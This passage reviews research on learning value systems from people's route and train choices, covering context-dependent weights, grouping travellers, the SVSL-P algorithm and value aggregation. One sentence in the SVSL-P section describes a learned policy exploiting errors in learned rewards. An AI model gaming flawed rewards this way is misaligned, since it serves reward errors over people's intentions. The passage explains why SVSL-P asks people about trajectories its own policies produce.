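The weight-learning method can count actions in recorded journeys, but in the experiments Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave it the simulated agents' true policies and computed the exact expected counts from those. This is equivalent to having unlimited data, which is unrealistic. A real driver's log might contain a few hundred trips, mostly from the same few starting points, so many of the counts would be zero or unreliable. The results show that the method can find suitable weights when the evidence is complete, but not how many journeys it would need.

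The researchers also built the simulated agents to satisfy every assumption of the model. The agents' rewards are additive, their weights are linear, and they have no motives besides the listed values. High accuracy in these conditions can't show whether the assumptions hold for people.

Roadworld's map of part of Shanghai came from Zhao and Liang's *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), which analysed 24,470 real taxi trips there from April 2015. Between one origin and destination, 59 trips followed 12 different routes. A Roadworld driver with fixed weights would take the same route every time, except when routes tied. The taxi trips are still compatible with the model, because different drivers may have different weights and traffic changes during the day. A program learning values from these trips would have to separate those causes from each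 other and from inconsistency in drivers' choices.

Zhao and Liang also found that about 80% of trips with fewer than 15 road links took the shortest path, and they left such short trips out of their main experiments. These trips would reveal little about a driver's weights, since the shortest path often does well on both time and fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conjecture that behavioural data will be relatively easy to obtain in the real world, and that expert comparisons will be the bottleneck. Journeys may be easy to collect in large numbers, but many of them could be uninformative.

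### Weights that depend on context

A person doesn't always weight their values the same way. Suppose the driver from the first example gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 on business trips and 0.5 on leisure trips. The driver will take the city route for business and the highway for leisure. A model with fixed weights can only account for both choices by setting the efficiency weight to about 0.73, where the two routes are equally good. It then can't predict which one the driver will take on a given day.

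In their 2025 symposium abstract, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt propose to make the weights a function of context. The score of option e for agent j in context c becomes

A_j(c, e) = W_j(c) · G(e)

where W_j(c) is the list of weights that the agent uses in that context, and the dot means that each weight multiplies the matching alignment before everything is added up. The grounding G stays the same for everyone. In the proposed architecture, one module computes the grounding from features of the option, such as a route's length and average speed. A second module, separate for each agent, computes the weights from features of the context, such as the purpose of the trip.

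The training data would consist of experts' comparisons of options on each value, and each agent's own preferences between options, labelled with the context. The program would look for the context-dependent weights that best fit the agents' preferences, but only among solutions whose grounding fits the experts' comparisons as well as possible. This priority would stop the program from distorting the meaning of ecology to explain one driver's odd choices. A simpler version would minimise both errors together, with an extra multiplier on the grounding error.

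An unrestricted function of context could fit almost anything. If time of day is a feature, the program might assign a driver different values at 9:00 and at 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of contexts that change the weights, for example by clustering similar contexts or learning explicit rules. A rule such as "on business trips, efficiency has a weight of 0.8" would also be easy for a person to check.

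This would relax the assumption of fixed weights while keeping the model readable. It would not help with the balanced route in the earlier example, because the weighting would still be linear within each context. It could also make the weights harder to identify, since a driver's journeys would have to be divided among several contexts, each with its own weights to learn. The abstract reports no experiment and leaves the implementation and a test on real route-choice data to future work. In their February 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues returned to weights that do not depend on context and let them vary between groups of people instead.

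## How does the research model a society whose members weigh values differently?

Suppose a navigation service recommends routes to Ana and Luis, who give efficiency weights of 0.7 and 0.2. If the service averages their weights, efficiency gets 0.45 and ecology 0.55. The back road then scores 0.665 and the motorway 0.57, so the service recommends the back road to Ana, who wouldn't choose it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, the 2025 paper with Degli-Esposti, addresses this problem. Drawing on the social sciences, the researchers argue that different groups in a society hold different value systems, and that a single averaged system can misrepresent them.

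The opposite extreme, one value system per person, would fit individuals best, but nobody could take in hundreds of lists of weights. The researchers expect people who grew up in the same social environment to have similar priorities, so they look for a small number of groups. They define the **value system of a society** as one shared grounding, a set of L value systems built on it, and an assignment β that places each person in one group.

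### Three measures of a good grouping

The program learns from simpler answers than the single-agent method needs. People compare two options and say which one serves a value better, or that the two serve it equally. They also say which option they would choose. They don't give a degree of preference.

The measures all use *discordance*, written d, which is the share of pairs that two sets of answers rank differently. For a society of n people:

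- **Coherence** measures how well the shared grounding matches people's own judgements about each value. It is 1 minus the average of d(learned alignment function for value v, person j's answers about v) over all people and values.
- **Representativeness** measures how well each group's value system predicts its members' choices. It is 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(value system of group β(j), choices of person j).
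- **Conciseness** measures how different the groups are. It is the smallest d(value system k, value system l) for any two groups k and l, so one pair of near-duplicates is enough to make it low.

Adding groups usually raises representativeness and lowers conciseness. In a hypothetical example, 100 travellers each compare ten pairs of trains. Fifty care about speed, 40 about price, and ten about price with a little comfort. The speed and price value systems rank four of the ten pairs differently, while the two price-based systems differ on only one. Because people are inconsistent, even the right value system gets one of each traveller's answers wrong.

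With two groups, the ten comfort-minded travellers join the price group, which gets two of their answers wrong. Representativeness is 0.89 and conciseness is 0.4. Giving those ten their own group raises representativeness to 0.90 but cuts conciseness to 0.1.

To choose between such solutions, the researchers adapt the Dunn index, a standard score for clustering, and maximise conciseness / (1 − representativeness). The solution with two groups scores 0.4 / 0.11 ≈ 3.6 and the one with three scores 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so two groups are better. As in the proposal for context-dependent weights, the program can consider only solutions whose grounding is as coherent as possible.

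### Learning the meanings and the groups together

A counterexample in the paper's supplement shows why learning the grounding first and the groups afterwards can fail. In it, route A is best on efficiency and worst on ecology, route B is the reverse, and route C is in between on both. A traveller prefers A to B and B to C.

Suppose route A scores 1 for efficiency and 0 for ecology, and route B scores 0 for efficiency and 1 for ecology. If route C scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for ecology give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the traveller's ranking. If C instead scores 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for ecology, no weights work, because ranking A above B requires more weight on efficiency and ranking B above C requires more weight on ecology. Yet both groundings order the routes identically on each value, so both have perfect coherence. Comparisons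 without degrees don't determine the size of the gaps between scores, so the program has to choose gaps that also fit people's overall choices.

The algorithm adapts a method for clustering people by their preferences, MaxMin-RLHF. Each value again has its own neural network, and each group has its own weights. The program keeps a small memory of candidate solutions and repeats the following steps:

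1. Pick a candidate from the memory, favouring the better ones. Some of the time, alter it at random by adding or removing a group and disturbing the networks and weights.
2. Assign each person to the group whose value system best predicts that person's choices.
3. Adjust the networks and weights to predict the choices better, to push the most similar groups apart, and to agree with the comparisons about each value. If coherence on a value drops below the best level reached so far, increase the penalty for errors on that value.
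4. Repeat the second and third steps a few times, then return the result to the memory. It replaces any candidate that it beats or equals on every measure. If the memory is full, delete the worst candidate.

The random changes are there because steps 2 and 3 alone tend to settle on the first reasonable grouping they reach.

### Swiss train travellers

The researchers tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train connections, 3,492 choices in all. The data include each connection's travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The three values are time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

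The researchers generated the travellers' answers about these values by rule instead of asking the travellers themselves. A connection counted as more time-efficient if it was faster, more cost-efficient if it was cheaper, and more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. Coherence reached 1.0 in every run, but this shows only that the networks can learn these rules, not that travellers agree on what comfort means.

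A single value system for everyone predicted 80.7% of choices. Using two groups raised this to 81.5%, and using three raised it to 84.5%. The Dunn index was highest for two groups, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was more noticeable. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, so its output could not be used to choose the number. The table shows averages over ten runs with three groups.

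| Group | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices predicted | On business trips | On shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | – | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The program did not see trip purposes during training, so their link to the groups is evidence that the groups reflect something about the travellers. The link is stronger for business than for shopping. These shares imply that more than half of the business travellers were in the time group, but only about a fifth of the shoppers were in the cost group. Most of the other shoppers were in the comfort group. Leisure was the most common purpose in all three groups. Income also fits the pattern, averaging about $84,000 in the time group and $69,000 in the cost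 group.

The label "comfort" may be misleading. In 28% of the choices, one connection had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, so the rule did not rank them and placed no constraint on the comfort network's predictions. The researchers suspect that this is why the single value system put almost all its weight on comfort. The same may be true of the largest of the three groups, because the comfort network also receives times and prices and could use them to explain choices that have little to do with comfort. The weight of 0.92 also depends on the scales of the scores, which the networks determine, as in the single-agent method.

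Using explicit values reduced accuracy in further experiments. A single neural network for the whole society, with no explicit values, predicted 96.4% of choices, far more than the three-group model. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. The network may also have memorised some choices, since the paper describes no separate test set for this survey. In either case, differences between groups explain only a small part of the choices that a single value system failed to predict. Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards was less accurate, at 75.0%, which supports learning them together.

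### From single choices to behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues worked with Vamplew and Dazeley to extend the method to decisions with many steps. The options are now trajectories, and the program also learns a policy for each group. Each policy should be on the Pareto front, meaning that no other policy serves one value better without serving another worse.

A fixed set of comparisons is risky here. A policy searches for whatever the learned rewards rate highly, and it may find trajectories unlike any that people compared. If the rewards are wrong there, the policy will exploit the error. The new algorithm, SVSL-P, therefore asks about trajectories that its own policies produce, so that people can correct the rewards where the policies are heading. It starts with a fixed set of comparisons and trains on them until coherence and representativeness reach 0.85. It then runs a loop with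 four parts:

1. **Exploration.** The program picks one group's weights at random, takes a step in the simulation with the policy for those weights, and stores the result. Occasionally it tries a random action.
2. **Questions.** At regular intervals, a random selection of agents compares pairs of stored trajectories, on each value and overall.
3. **Regrouping.** The program reassigns the agents and updates the rewards and weights, much as before. It merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
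4. **Policy learning.** After every step, the program improves its policy using the current rewards. One network serves all the groups, because it takes the weights as an input.

The formula for choosing between groupings also changed. The program now minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which gives conciseness less influence. In the example with 100 travellers, two groups still score better than three, but only narrowly (0.079 against 0.091).

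### Two simulated societies

The first test uses the Firefighters simulation, with 15 agents who have five different sets of weights among them. In the second, a car crosses a grid of roads, and the values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy areas). This test has 28 agents with 14 different sets of weights among them. All the agents in a society share one grounding.

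The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL is a version of the 2025 algorithm that learns only from the fixed comparisons. PbMORL, by Mu, Luan and Jia, collects answers during learning and covers the whole range of possible weights. It doesn't form groups, so the researchers added a grouping step at the end. PbMORL also needs answers from the standpoint of any set of weights, whereas SVSL-P needs agents to answer only about their own priorities and their understanding of the values.

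Hypervolume, one of the measures in the results, describes how good a set of policies is. With two values, it is the area of all outcomes that at least one policy equals or beats on both values, measured from a fixed poor outcome. If that outcome is (0, 0) and one policy achieves (3, 1) and another (1, 3), each covers an area of 3. The two areas overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 5. With three values, it is a volume. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last two rows cover the policies of the final groups.

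| | Firefighters: SVSL | Firefighters: PbMORL | Firefighters: SVSL-P | Car: SVSL | Car: PbMORL | Car: SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Lowest coherence on any value | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Conciseness | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Hypervolume | 0 | 31.39 | 38.83 | 0.475 | 1.191 | 1.175 |
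| Largest loss in weighted score | 46.7 | 1.24 | 0.17 | 18.6 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

In Firefighters, SVSL predicted 91.5% of the agents' held-out choices, yet its policies were useless, with a hypervolume of zero. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will behave.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from asking at the right time, because SVSL-P also received far more answers than SVSL, which had 100 overall comparisons per agent. According to the settings in the full version of the paper, SVSL-P asked 11 of the 15 firefighters to compare 300 pairs of trajectories each, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That is 1.32 million comparisons, or an average of 88,000 per agent, and each required an answer for every value plus one overall. People couldn't answer that many questions, though simulated agents can. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues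 say that real applications would need fewer.

In Firefighters, SVSL-P clearly beats PbMORL on every measure except conciseness. In the car environment, its lead in representativeness is small, and PbMORL's hypervolume is slightly larger (1.191 against 1.175), though the hypervolume gap is smaller than the variation between runs. PbMORL also ended with more distinct policies on its front, about seven on average against five, which makes a large hypervolume easier to reach.

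In Firefighters, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's group policies were on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. Most of SVSL-P's other policies must have been close to the front, since the largest loss in weighted score averaged 0.17, while the totals for each value on the front range from about 4 to 7.5.

The groups are less convincing. A conciseness of 0.049 means that the two most similar groups disagree on about one comparison in 20, and in some runs two groups ended up with the same policy. SVSL-P found four or five groups in Firefighters, close to the five sets of weights, but only four to six in the car environment, which had 14 sets of weights. Different weights can lead to almost the same choices, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes the number of groups a poor guide to how many distinct value systems a society contains.

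### Do people agree on what values mean?

The model assumes a shared grounding, meaning that members of the society agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that a near-consensus of this kind exists within human societies and in many fields, such as medicine. They also need the assumption because two people's weights on "safety" are comparable only if safety means the same thing to both.

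The assumption probably holds better in medicine, because practitioners share training and professional codes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* concedes that it may not hold in multicultural societies. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) give the example of funerals, where people in Western cultures show respect by wearing black, whereas Asian cultures favour white.

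Suppose two mourners both care most about respect, but one wears black and the other white. If the shared grounding defines black as respectful, the program can explain the white clothes only by giving that mourner a low weight on respect. It would treat a disagreement about what respect means as a difference in priorities. Low coherence could reveal this error if the researchers ask people what the values mean. Neither paper tests such a case, because the train study generated the meanings by rule and the simulated agents share them by design. Both papers leave groundings that differ between people to future work.

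### One consensus or several groups

Lera-Leri and colleagues study a related problem, value aggregation, which combines many value systems into one. Unlike Holgado-Sánchez's method, theirs lets people start with different meanings as well as different priorities, and it merges both. For each number in the value system, it looks for the consensus x that minimises

U_p = [Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|^p]^(1/p)

where xᵢ is person i's number and wᵢ is that person's influence. The parameter p sets the ethical principle. Suppose that five people with equal influence give ecology weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. With p = 1, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian, the consensus is the median, 0.2, and the fifth person has no effect beyond being on the high side. With p = 2 it is the mean, 0.3. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the egalitarian solution, 0.5, which minimises the largest disagreement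 but is at least 0.3 away from everybody. A method with groups could instead put the first four people together and the fifth in a separate group.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also object that aggregation is too demanding because people must rate numerically how well every possible decision serves every value. Comparisons are easier to make. But Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't need such ratings in their study of a Dutch municipality's energy policy. They used a method that estimates value systems from how residents divided 100 points among six policies and the reasons they gave.

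The two approaches also suit different decisions. A navigation service can treat each group differently, but a municipality has to adopt one energy policy for everyone. Even if it knows that its residents form three groups, it still needs a way to combine the groups' priorities.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, counted only one proposed method for aggregating value systems. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, have since developed an approach in which each person states how far they are willing to move from their own value system, and people whose systems are close enough gradually converge on a shared one. Each resulting group has its own weights and meanings for the values, so the method doesn't need a grounding that the whole society shares. The team's grant numbers match those of VAE and EVASAI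 except for the final digits, so the two teams probably belong to the same coordinated projects.

In the Dutch data, which covered 876 residents, the number of groups depended heavily on how flexible people were assumed to be, falling from 45 under the strictest limits to eight, three and finally one as the limits loosened. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was to make the municipality a major energy supplier, which another group ranked last. The agreements were generally closer to individuals' own value systems than the consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues was, though this is largely to be expected when more than one agreement is allowed. This grouping method starts from value systems that have already been estimated, whereas Holgado-Sánchez's method learns them from people's comparisons.
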